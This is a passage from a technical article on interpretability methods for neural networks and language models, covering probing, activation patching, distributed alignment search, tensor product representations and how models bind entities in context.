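Every new state has a dot product of zero with $w$, so that probe can no longer tell the states apart. Another probe might still find the property along a different direction, so the researchers repeated the process until a new probe did barely better than guessing. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The intact model predicted about 94% of words correctly.

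| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

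A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing this information did not hurt performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance, though six is a small sample.

The result for phrase boundaries depends on the task. BERT reached the 94% accuracy because it could see the word it had to predict, and repeating a visible word hardly requires knowing where phrases begin. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in layers before the one they altered.

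The large drops also need careful interpretation. For grammatical relations, the procedure removed 738 directions from vectors of only 768 numbers, so a large drop is unsurprising. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property.

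Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried mean projection, which removes only one direction per label. That direction is the average state with the label minus the average of all the others. Removing the 41 directions for grammatical relations lowered word prediction accuracy to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. For the 45 parts of speech, accuracy fell to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% for random directions. A third method, LEACE, gave similar but smaller drops. BERT seems to use these properties, but much of the damage in the original experiment probably came from losing other information. They did not retest phrase boundaries because the data was unavailable.

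### Correcting the hidden state

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used probes to repair information instead of removing it. They trained probes on the LSTM in which Lakretz and colleagues later found the number units, to predict whether the main verb should be singular or plural. In sentences where the LSTM chose the wrong verb form, the probes were less accurate from the subject onwards, and worse than chance after a distracting noun.

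They therefore paused the LSTM just after the subject, compared the probe's prediction with the correct number, and moved the hidden state a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error $E$:

$$h \leftarrow h - 0.5\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial h}$$

They changed the cell in the same way, then let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence normally. Without the correction, the network gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests" after "An official estimate issued in 2003". The correction made "suggests" clearly more probable.

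On the 41 ordinary sentences, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, a gain of only three sentences. The 369 nonsense sentences, which kept the grammar but replaced the words, are better evidence. Accuracy on these rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, or 18 more correct sentences. The correction requires knowing the right answer, so it is useful for testing the hidden state but isn't a practical way to improve a language model. Comparing it with equally large steps in random directions would have made the test stronger. Still, changing the state along directions a probe had found changed the verb several words later, so the LSTM used at least part of the information these probes read.

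### Swapping states between sentences

Activation patching replaces part of a model's hidden state for one input with the corresponding part for another. It is also called an interchange intervention, especially when the replaced part is supposed to match a variable in some proposed algorithm. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, use pairs such as these:

- "The author near the senators" should continue with "is".
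- "The authors near the senators" should continue with "are".

To patch the subject, a researcher runs the model on the plural sentence and saves the hidden state at "authors" after some layer. The researcher then runs the model on the singular sentence, replaces the state at "author" with the saved one, and runs the remaining layers. If the model now predicts "are", the saved state must contain something that determines the verb. "Senators" appears in both sentences, so it can't explain the change.

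The size of the effect is a log odds-ratio, where $p$ is a probability before the swap and $p'$ a probability after it:

$$\log\left(\frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})} \cdot \frac{p'(\text{are})}{p'(\text{is})}\right)$$

Suppose only these two verbs are possible and the swap lowers the probability of "is" from 0.9 to 0.2. The score is then $\log(9 \times 4) \approx 3.6$. If a swap has no effect, the score is 0.

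Repeating the swap at different layers and positions shows where the information is at each stage. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) found that swapping the subject noun's state in early layers changed the verb to match the new noun. In a related task about who saw whom, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) found that the swap works at the subject in early layers and at the last token in late ones.

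But a whole hidden state holds much more than grammatical number, so swapping all of it shows that the state matters but not which part.

### Learning what to swap

Swapping individual units doesn't solve this if the code is distributed. In the earlier example of two rotated features, "plural" was $(0.71, 0.71)$ and "past tense" was $(-0.71, 0.71)$. Suppose we want to make a past-tense state plural by copying one unit from a state that is plural but not past. Copying the first unit gives $(0.71, 0.71)$, which is plural but no longer past, and copying the second changes nothing because it is $0.71$ in both states.

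Rotating both states back by 45 degrees fixes the problem. The past-tense state becomes $(0, 1)$ and the plural one $(1, 0)$, so copying the first coordinate of the plural state into the past-tense state gives $(1, 1)$, which is both plural and past. Undoing the rotation gives $(0, 1.41)$, the sum of the two original feature vectors.

With real networks, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns it by gradient descent while the network stays fixed. If $R$ is the rotation and $P$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, the new state is

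$$h' = R^\top\big(P R\, h_{\text{source}} + (I - P) R\, h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The search needs a proposed algorithm to predict what each swap should do. In one of their tasks, a network receives two pairs of objects and should answer "true" if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm computes whether the left pair is equal, then whether the right pair is equal, and then compares the two results.

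For example, the base input could be (A, A, B, B) and the source (C, D, E, E). The algorithm answers "true" for the base, but replacing its left-pair result, "equal", with the source's "unequal" changes the answer to "false". If certain rotated coordinates of the network hold the left-pair result, replacing their values with the source's should also change the network's answer to "false". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such replacements for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Training adjusts $R$ to make this share as large as possible.

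In the network's first layer, the best learned rotation reached an accuracy of 1.00. The best match that Geiger and colleagues found by searching groups of individual units reached 0.60, and the unit-by-unit match closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. Guessing would give 0.50. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the examples used to learn the rotation.

Even a perfect score may not show that a model stores the variable being tested. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another, for example when "taxi" in the first becomes "car" in the second. They found coordinates that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But a further rotation split those coordinates into two parts that almost perfectly matched the identities of the two words, so BERT had stored both words there rather than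 the relation between them.

Because the search trains its own intervention, it may find a way to control the output that the model doesn't normally use. Geiger and colleagues checked this on untrained networks. The search failed on small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Arora and colleagues made a similar check across 29 grammatical tasks. In the language model Pythia-410m, swapping values along the direction found by alignment search scored 10.24 on the log odds-ratio, against 3.69 for a linear probe's direction and 0.05 for a random one. After they adjusted for how well each method could force arbitrary outputs, alignment search scored 3.96 and the probe 4.20.

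### How often does the model use what a probe finds?

The probe's score of 3.69 suggests that probes for grammar often find directions that affect the output. But in *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) found little such effect on other tasks in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Probes could read the relevant variable almost perfectly by step 1,000 of training, yet in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, adding the probe's direction to the hidden state had no more effect than adding a random direction. The two results don't directly conflict, because Arora and colleagues used a different intervention, swapping in a value that the model had produced for another sentence. Still, Xun's result shows that a direction that is good for reading a variable may be poor for changing it.

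Small networks with a known task make it easier to see how a model can encode something and still appear not to use it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on sequences such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure. Removing the directions for depth or the main directions for distance from the residual stream had almost no effect. But blocking attention from the closing bracket to its opening partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points in the harder versions of the task. Blocking a random attention link reduced it by 1.4 points.

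The model probably does use depth and distance, but in a way that the first removal test missed. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that the attention head compares, they found that both properties help determine where it attends. In a version of the experiment with subject–verb agreement, the model also depended on one attention link, from the verb to the subject. Blocking that link reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. Both tasks depend on retrieving a single token, so the contrast might be less sharp in tasks that combine several pieces of information.

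In larger models, only part of what a probe reads may affect the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, to give false answers about factual statements. They used a sparse autoencoder to split a truth probe's direction into features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap was smaller on statements they had not used to choose the features, where removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

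Grammatical number shows a similar mixture. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) removed plural features from the states of subject nouns in Pythia-70m, and the model switched to singular verbs. Singular features had less effect, which fits the singular default that Jumelet and colleagues found in an LSTM. But other features also marked plural nouns and had no effect on the verb when Solinsky and Pakhomov altered them. A probe for number could rely on those features just as easily.

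## How can one vector record who did what to whom?

A complete list of the features in a hidden state could still leave out how they fit together. Suppose three words have the vectors cats = (1, 2), chase = (0, 3) and dogs = (3, 1), and a sentence's vector is the sum of its words' vectors. Then

$$\text{cats} + \text{chase} + \text{dogs} = (4, 6) = \text{dogs} + \text{chase} + \text{cats}$$

Addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same code. Cognitive scientists call the difficulty of recording which elements belong together the binding problem.

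Adding vectors for the labels "subject" and "object" doesn't solve the problem, because cats + subject + dogs + object is the same sum as dogs + subject + cats + object. The sum includes both labels but doesn't record which word each label belongs to. Separate vectors for "cats as subject", "cats as object" and so on would work, but 50,000 words and 100 positions would need five million vectors, and whatever a network learned about "cats" as a subject would not carry over to "cats" as an object.

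In 1988 the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn turned this difficulty into a general objection to neural networks as models of the mind. They argued that thought, like language, is systematic, so anyone who can think that the cat chased the dog can also think that the dog chased the cat. A system of symbols explains this, because the same parts and rules produce both thoughts. A network that only associates patterns could have one ability without the other. Someone could design a network that behaves systematically, but Fodor and Pylyshyn held that it would merely implement a symbol system.

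### Multiplying words by roles

Paul Smolensky's answer, set out in full in 1990, was the tensor product representation. It treats a sentence as a set of fillers, such as "cats", each paired with a role, such as "subject". Every filler and role has its own vector. To bind a filler $f$ to a role $r$, one multiplies each number in $f$ by each number in $r$. The result is a matrix, written $f \otimes r$, and the sum of these matrices represents the whole sentence.

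Let subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1), and keep the vectors for the two nouns. The verb has the same role in both sentences and adds the same matrix to each, so we can leave it out. For "cats chase dogs", the code is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

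and for "dogs chase cats" it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column is (4, 3) in both matrices because it is the sum of the two noun vectors. The second column differs because it depends on which noun has which role.

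Recovering a filler is called unbinding. It takes a vector $u$ whose dot product is 1 with the role we want and 0 with the other. For the subject, that vector is (0.5, 0.5):

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \text{cats}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \text{dogs}$$

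Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted combination of the others. Adding a third role for the verb would therefore require a third dimension to keep unbinding exact. With more roles than dimensions, unbinding can still work approximately.

### The same structure in disguise

A hidden state is a vector and not a matrix, so write the two codes as (4, −2, 3, 1) and (4, 2, 3, −1). Now multiply each by

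$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

"Cats chase dogs" becomes the vector (6, 8, 12, 13), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (8, 12, 14, 13). The last unit has the same value for both sentences, and no unit stands for a word or a role, so the units can't be labeled one by one.

Nothing has disappeared, though. If $z_1$ to $z_4$ are the new numbers, the subject's vector is

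$$\left(\frac{z_1 + z_2 - z_3}{2},\ \frac{z_3 - z_2}{2}\right)$$

This gives (1, 2) for the first sentence and (3, 1) for the second. These are weighted sums, so the next layer of a network could extract the subject as easily as before.

### Looking for the structure in trained networks

The example shows that a vector can store a sentence this way, but not that any trained network does. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this with a method called DISCOVER. Smolensky is one of the authors. They assume that a network's vector for an input is approximately

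$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

and train the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to bring $E$ as close as possible to the real vector. Then they give $E$ to the rest of the network in place of the real vector. If the network still produces the right output, the formula has captured what the network needs.

Their first example is a GRU that reverses lists of up to six letters, such as Q M Z C. Its encoder reads the list into a single vector, and its decoder writes the reversed list from that vector. The letters are the fillers, but the researchers have to propose the roles, so they compared five schemes for assigning them.

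| Role scheme | Role of Z in Q M Z C |
|---|---|
| Left to right | third |
| Right to left | second from the end |
| Bidirectional | third, and second from the end |
| Neighbours | between M and C |
| Bag of words | the same role as every other letter |

With bidirectional roles, the decoder reversed at least 99.98% of the lists correctly in each of ten training runs. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, which makes sense for a network that must output the last item first. Left-to-right roles and the bag of words, which leaves out order, both gave poor approximations.

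McCoy and colleagues repeated this with four kinds of network and three tasks: copying, reversing, and alternating letters from the two ends of the list. Bidirectional roles averaged 97.3% accuracy in the worst of the twelve combinations and above 99% in the others. The neighbour scheme always did worse, even though it has 729 roles and the bidirectional scheme has only 21, so extra parameters alone do not produce a good fit. For networks trained to sort the letters alphabetically, a task where input order is irrelevant, even the bag of words did reasonably well.

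A good fit doesn't prove that the network uses exactly the proposed roles. Bidirectional roles include left-to-right positions, so they could perfectly approximate a network that stores only left-to-right positions. All the major alternatives to Smolensky's scheme, such as holographic reduced representations, are special cases of the formula once it includes $W$. DISCOVER can therefore show that some code in this family fits, but not which one the network uses.

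### Sentences in large language models

Large language models have no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the final period, the first position where the model has read everything. They tested five layers in each of seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B. For each layer, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding sentence or list from the vector at the period, then gave the decoder DISCOVER's approximation of that vector instead.

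The decoder reconstructed every sentence such as "The spy helped the poet" from the approximation when the roles were subject, verb and object. But the subject is always the second word in this template, so the roles "subject" and "second word" always apply to the same word.

In sentences with more varied grammar, where the two can be told apart, bidirectional word positions fitted much better than roles based on grammar. This might have been because the decoder had to write the words in order, so the researchers trained new decoders to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence instead. Word positions still fitted best. The vector at the period seems to hold something closer to a sequence of words than to a record of who did what to whom, though a reader could work out the grammar from that sequence.

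For these varied sentences, the decoders did better with the approximation than with the real vectors they were trained on. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, they reconstructed 96% of sentences from the approximation and 71% from the real vectors. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the real vectors follow the role structure imperfectly, that the decoders learned to rely on this structure, and that DISCOVER supplies a cleaner version of it. This is plausible, but DISCOVER builds its vector from the actual words and positions, so it can restore details that the model's own vector blurred or lost. The higher score therefore shows what the decoders rely on, but it overstates how much of the sentence the language model stored at the period.

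### Replacing and editing the vectors of GPT-OSS

Those experiments tested a new decoder, not the language model's own behaviour. McCoy and colleagues therefore gave GPT-OSS six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, turning sentences into the passive, changing past tense to present, and turning statements into questions. They replaced the model's vectors with the approximations in all 25 layers, at every position that varied from problem to problem, and let the model write its answer from them.

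The best scheme assumed that each token's vector holds that token and all earlier ones. A role in this scheme has two parts, the position of the earlier word and the position of the token whose vector holds it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" contains "spy" with the role "subject noun, as stored at the object noun". Average accuracy with the approximations was at most 2.36 percentage points below the model's own, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector held only its own token did worse, so the model seems to combine several words in one vector.

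The inputs were narrow. Every arithmetic problem had three numbers between −9 and 9, one multiplication and one addition, and simple grammars generated the sentences for the language tasks. The researchers also wrote the roles for each task by hand. Nobody has a list of the right roles for ordinary text, and this form of DISCOVER cannot find one.

The formula also predicts how to edit a vector. Changing "spy" to "astronaut" requires subtracting the term that binds "spy" to its role and adding the same term with "astronaut" in its place. These edits change all the numbers in a vector by precise amounts, so they don't assume that a word has its own units. Across 31 kinds of edit, GPT-OSS gave the intended new answer 90.3% of the time on average. For example, editing the vector to change the 3 in "−2 + 3 * −4" to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8%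 of the time.

Other edits kept the words and changed their roles. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers moved "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model continued as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving an adjective worked 98.0% of the time, a relative clause 95.8% and a prepositional phrase 89.2%.

The two kinds of edit differed in how many vectors the researchers had to change. Replacing a word only at its own position usually worked almost as well as replacing it everywhere, even though later vectors still held traces of the old word. Moving a word to a new role by changing only the vector at its position was much less reliable. In GPT-OSS, then, a word's identity is fairly local to its token, while sentence structure is spread over many tokens. Someone who examined only the vector at "polite" could identify the adjective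 but miss much of what determines which noun it describes.

Moving a word also changes its place in the sequence, so the edits might have worked by changing word order alone. McCoy and colleagues checked this with pairs of sentences like these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognized the librarian."
- "The dancer recognized the popular tutor behind the librarian."

Moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth to eighth place in both sentences, but in the first it moves into the object, and in the second it moves out of the object into the phrase after it. Each edit always worked on the sentence it was made for and never on the other, though it should have worked on both if only word order mattered. In some sentences with relative clauses, an edit made for another sentence did work, up to 61% of the time, so word order probably has some effect there.

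These results bear on Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection because they suggest that a standard network can learn something like symbolic structure without anyone designing it in. However, 90.3% is too low for an exact symbol system. McCoy and colleagues favour an intermediate view that Smolensky proposed in 1988, in which networks approach symbol systems without fully becoming them. The failed edits don't settle the question, because they could equally come from a poor choice of roles or from errors in DISCOVER's approximation.

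### Deriving other methods from the same formula

Zhang Enyan and Thomas McCoy argue in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that if hidden states follow this formula, the formula should explain why other interpretability methods work. They derive four of these methods from it and build a version of each from fitted filler and role vectors.

The simplest is the analogy by addition, best known from "king − man + woman ≈ queen". For lists of numbers, the formula predicts

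$$\langle 2\ 1\ 7\rangle - \langle 3\ 1\ 0\rangle + \langle 3\ 5\ 0\rangle = \langle 2\ 5\ 7\rangle$$

where the brackets mean the network's vector for a list. The second and third lists differ only in having a 1 or a 5 in second place, so everything else cancels and leaves $W\big((f_5 - f_1) \otimes r_{2nd}\big)$. Adding this to the first vector replaces its 1 with a 5. In small recurrent networks, the vector closest to the result was the right one 99.2% of the time.

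A linear probe amounts to unbinding, because undoing $W$, then unbinding a role, then comparing the result with every filler vector are all linear steps that combine into a single matrix. Zhang and McCoy built probes this way, without training them on labels, and compared them with ordinary probes. ModernBERT and EmbeddingGemma are transformers that produce one vector per sentence.

| What the probe reads | Trained probe | Probe built from the formula |
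|---|---|---|
| Subject, ModernBERT | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| Object, ModernBERT | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| Subject, EmbeddingGemma | 99.8% | 100% |
| First number, GRU that reverses lists | 58.7% | 57.3% |
| Last number, GRU that reverses lists | 100% | 100% |

Both probes often fail on the first number, but the GRU's decoder always reverses the list correctly, so the vector must contain that number. Unbinding is exact only if one can undo $W$, and here $W$ compresses 4,096 numbers into 256. The GRU might also encode some positions by magnitude instead of direction.

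For the sparse autoencoder, Zhang and McCoy created one feature for each pair of a word and a role, such as "actor as subject". It accounted for 96% of the variation in the vectors on average, slightly less than trained autoencoders. Its features mostly matched their intended concepts better than those of ordinary autoencoders, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers had supplied the concepts. They also reproduced activation patching, which ordinarily gets a replacement state by running the model on a second sentence. They calculated the state by exchanging "linguist" for "actor" in the subject role. In three language models, the effects at different layers and positions correlated above 0.999 with those of ordinary patching.

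The formula fits language models less closely. On sentences with a fixed template, it accounted for 64% to 74% of the variation in the vectors for the period that ends each sentence, compared with at least 90% for the models that produce sentence vectors. The rest could be noise or information that the chosen roles leave out.

A different code could explain much of the same evidence. Suppose a network had a separate vector for every pair of word and role, so that the vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" had nothing in common. Analogies would still work because the unchanged pairs would cancel, patching would still work, and a sparse autoencoder could still find one direction per pair. These results are good evidence that the contributions of the pairs add together, but weaker evidence that the network builds each pair from a reusable word and a reusable role.

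### Do the pairs share their parts?

A better test is to predict the vector for a pair that DISCOVER was not trained on. McCoy and colleagues removed certain pairs from its training data, so that "scientist", for example, might appear as an object but never as a subject. If the network gives each pair an unrelated vector, the remaining data can't show what "scientist as subject" should look like. The best strategy would then be to place the words from familiar pairs correctly and assign the others to the empty positions at random. With $n$ unseen pairs, this succeeds $1/n!$ of the time, or about 17% for three.

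DISCOVER did much better than this for nearly all the small networks, for the period vectors in all seven language models, and for five of the six GPT-OSS tasks. It did not in arithmetic, where even with the best settings it got 43% of problems with two unseen pairs right, compared with 50% for random placement. Zhang and McCoy report similar tests on six recurrent networks, whose decoders were correct 94% of the time on average when the approximation contained at least one unseen pair.

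These successes depended on a penalty that McCoy and colleagues added to the training to keep the word and role vectors small. When those vectors are large enough, DISCOVER can itself learn an independent code for every pair, and fitting familiar pairs does not prevent this. For period vectors from three language models, accuracy with five unseen pairs was 0% without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. The result still holds because the penalty could not have created a regularity that the language models' vectors lacked. But high accuracy on familiar pairs alone is weak evidence that the pairs share their parts.

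The test also concerns only DISCOVER's training, not that of the language models, which had surely read sentences with scientists as subjects. Networks often do badly on new combinations. In experiments by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen in 2020, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop a systematic code only for the combinations it has seen in training. If so, finding such a code wouldn't guarantee the systematic behaviour Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

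In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for shared parts in the hidden states of a transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier work had found that linear probes could read the board from these hidden states using 192 directions, one for each combination of the 64 squares and their three possible contents (empty, the current player's piece or the opponent's piece).

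Lee and colleagues treated the squares as roles and their contents as fillers. Their probe converts a hidden state $h$ into a matrix $B$ and gives square $s$ and content $c$ the score

$$r_s^\top B\, f_c, \qquad B = M(h)$$

where $M$ is a learned linear map. It reached 99% accuracy, the same as the separate probes, with 56,582 learned numbers instead of 98,304. When they used the square and content vectors to change a piece in the hidden state, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board almost without error.

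A probe's result depends only on the differences between a square's three scores, so two directions per square are enough. The separate probes then need only 65,536 numbers, which cuts the saving in parameters from 42% to about 14%. The square vectors have some visible order, with neighbouring rows and columns arranged much as they are on the board. But editing with the original directions worked about equally well, so the model's behaviour does not show that it relies on the shared structure.

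### How language models find the matching word

DISCOVER describes the vectors without explaining how the network computes them or how later layers use them. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that networks calculate tensor products. Research on how models keep track of people and objects in a text comes closer to explaining the process, and it suggests that binding works differently. A transformer keeps a vector for every token, so it need not put a whole sentence into one vector. It can leave "Ann" and "pie" where they are, label them as belonging together, and use attention to get from one to the other. Adding a label to each word's vector would then be enough, because labels lose their attachment to words only when the model adds everything into a single vector.

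In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that the marks are abstract labels, which they called binding IDs. If a text gives the contents of several boxes, each box shares an ID with its contents, and the model answers a question about a box by finding the item with the same ID. When they replaced one item's vector with another's, the model assigned the new item to the box. When they swapped the positions of two items' vectors, the model still matched each item to its original box. IDs from one task also worked in an entirely different one.

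An ID might just record order, with the first box matched to the first item. Qin Dai, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui note in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) that the ID and the order are interchangeable when each entity has one attribute. They found a subspace of the hidden state that mainly encodes the order of entities and attributes, and report that it is crucial to binding.

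Order is only part of the answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used interchange interventions to separate three ways a model might find a word. Each prompt listed what four people love and ended with a question about one of them. In the first, the pairs were Ann and ale, Joe and jam, Pete and pie, and Tim and tea, and the question was what Tim loves. In the second, they were Joe and ale, Ann and pie, Pete and jam, and Tim and tea, and the question was what Ann loves. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last token of the second prompt into the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer. The model's new answer shows what information the copied state contained.

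| Answer after the swap | What the model used from the copied state |
|---|---|
| jam | The position of the pair, which was second in the other prompt |
| ale | The person in the question, Ann |
| pie | A pointer to the answer itself, "pie" |
| tea | None of these |

When the prompt contained 20 groups of words, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. For the middle groups, position accounted for only about 20% of its answers, and many of its other answers came from nearby groups. The model compensated for this imprecise information about position with the other two methods, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call lexical and reflexive. They found the same mixture of methods in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

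The reflexive method is useful because a token can draw only on earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" cannot contain "tea". The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a vector for Tim that contains "tea", and needs some other pointer to "Tim". To check that the copied state held a pointer and not the answer itself, the researchers copied the state from a second prompt whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the first. The model did not answer "cod" after the swap, but it did when they copied the state one layer later, after retrieval.

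A formula that combines all three methods matched the model's predictions with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put unrelated sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in all, the lexical method weakened and position became even less precise for the earlier groups. They suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

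These results don't rule out a tensor product code, because a binding ID or a position in a list could serve as a role. But if the roles were cleanly separated, the model could retrieve the tenth pair as reliably as the first, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list. McCoy and colleagues tested language models on lists of at most five words, so their results don't show whether DISCOVER would fit as well on lists long enough that models begin to confuse neighboring pairs.

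## Is information always stored as a direction?

Linear probes, amnesic probing, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search all look for directions in a hidden state. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that distributed alignment search assumes the linear representation hypothesis, because it only rotates the axes. If a network stored information in another way, all of these methods could miss it.

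*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that networks encode some features as directions, from a strong form, that they encode every feature this way.

It is reasonable to start by assuming that information is stored as directions, because the next layer usually begins by multiplying the state by a matrix, which can read many such features in one step. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that this may push networks toward linear codes, and adds that researchers have repeatedly found single directions that predict and control sentiment, truthfulness or refusal. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), linear codes also have room for exponentially many features, even if a linear map must be able to read each one.

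Still, researchers assume the hypothesis more often than they test it. The survey lists 11 papers that report supporting examples and more than three times as many that use the hypothesis to justify a method. The weak form is also nearly impossible to refute, because it covers only "some" features and its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of them. Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore want each claim to name one feature, one model, one place in that model and one dataset.

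Whether a model seems to store information as a direction can depend on which feature researchers look for. In the Othello transformer, linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62% to 75% accurate, and researchers at first reported that the model stored the board nonlinearly. But linear probes can read whether a piece belongs to the player about to move. A black piece is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. A piece's colour therefore depends on whose piece it is and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of those two facts can compute it.

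### A network that stores position as size

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear counterexample to the strong claim that information is always stored as a direction. Small GRUs read one to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols, and then had to repeat them in order. During repetition, each token a network wrote became its next input. The hidden state at the end of the reading phase had to hold the whole sequence. Networks with 48 units repeated 95% of new sequences without a mistake, those with 64 units 97%, and larger ones nearly all.

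Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position had its own set of directions. To test this, they used a version of distributed alignment search that also learns which rotated dimensions belong to which position. Suppose one sequence is "X d Y c" and another is "b 4 a 1". Copying the dimensions for the first and third positions from the second sequence's state into the first's should make the network write "b d a c". This worked in the largest networks and failed in the smaller ones.

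They next guessed that the networks stored pairs of neighbouring tokens. This would work for a network that sees its own output, because after writing "d" it could find the pair that begins with "d" and write its second token. Pairs alone would not be enough for a sequence with repeated tokens. Pairs explained the networks with 256 units and about half the cases at 128 units, but almost nothing at 48 or 64.

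The third hypothesis came from looking at the update gates. In a network with 1,024 units, different units closed their gates sharply at different positions, and each froze what it held at that point. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new token changed the state less than the one before. Perhaps, then, the small networks recorded a token's position by the size of its vector. To change the token at position $j$ under this hypothesis, one computes

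$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

where $e$ is a vector learned for each token, the same at every position, and $s_j$ is a learned scale that depends mainly on an exponential function of $j$.

| What the intervention changes | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
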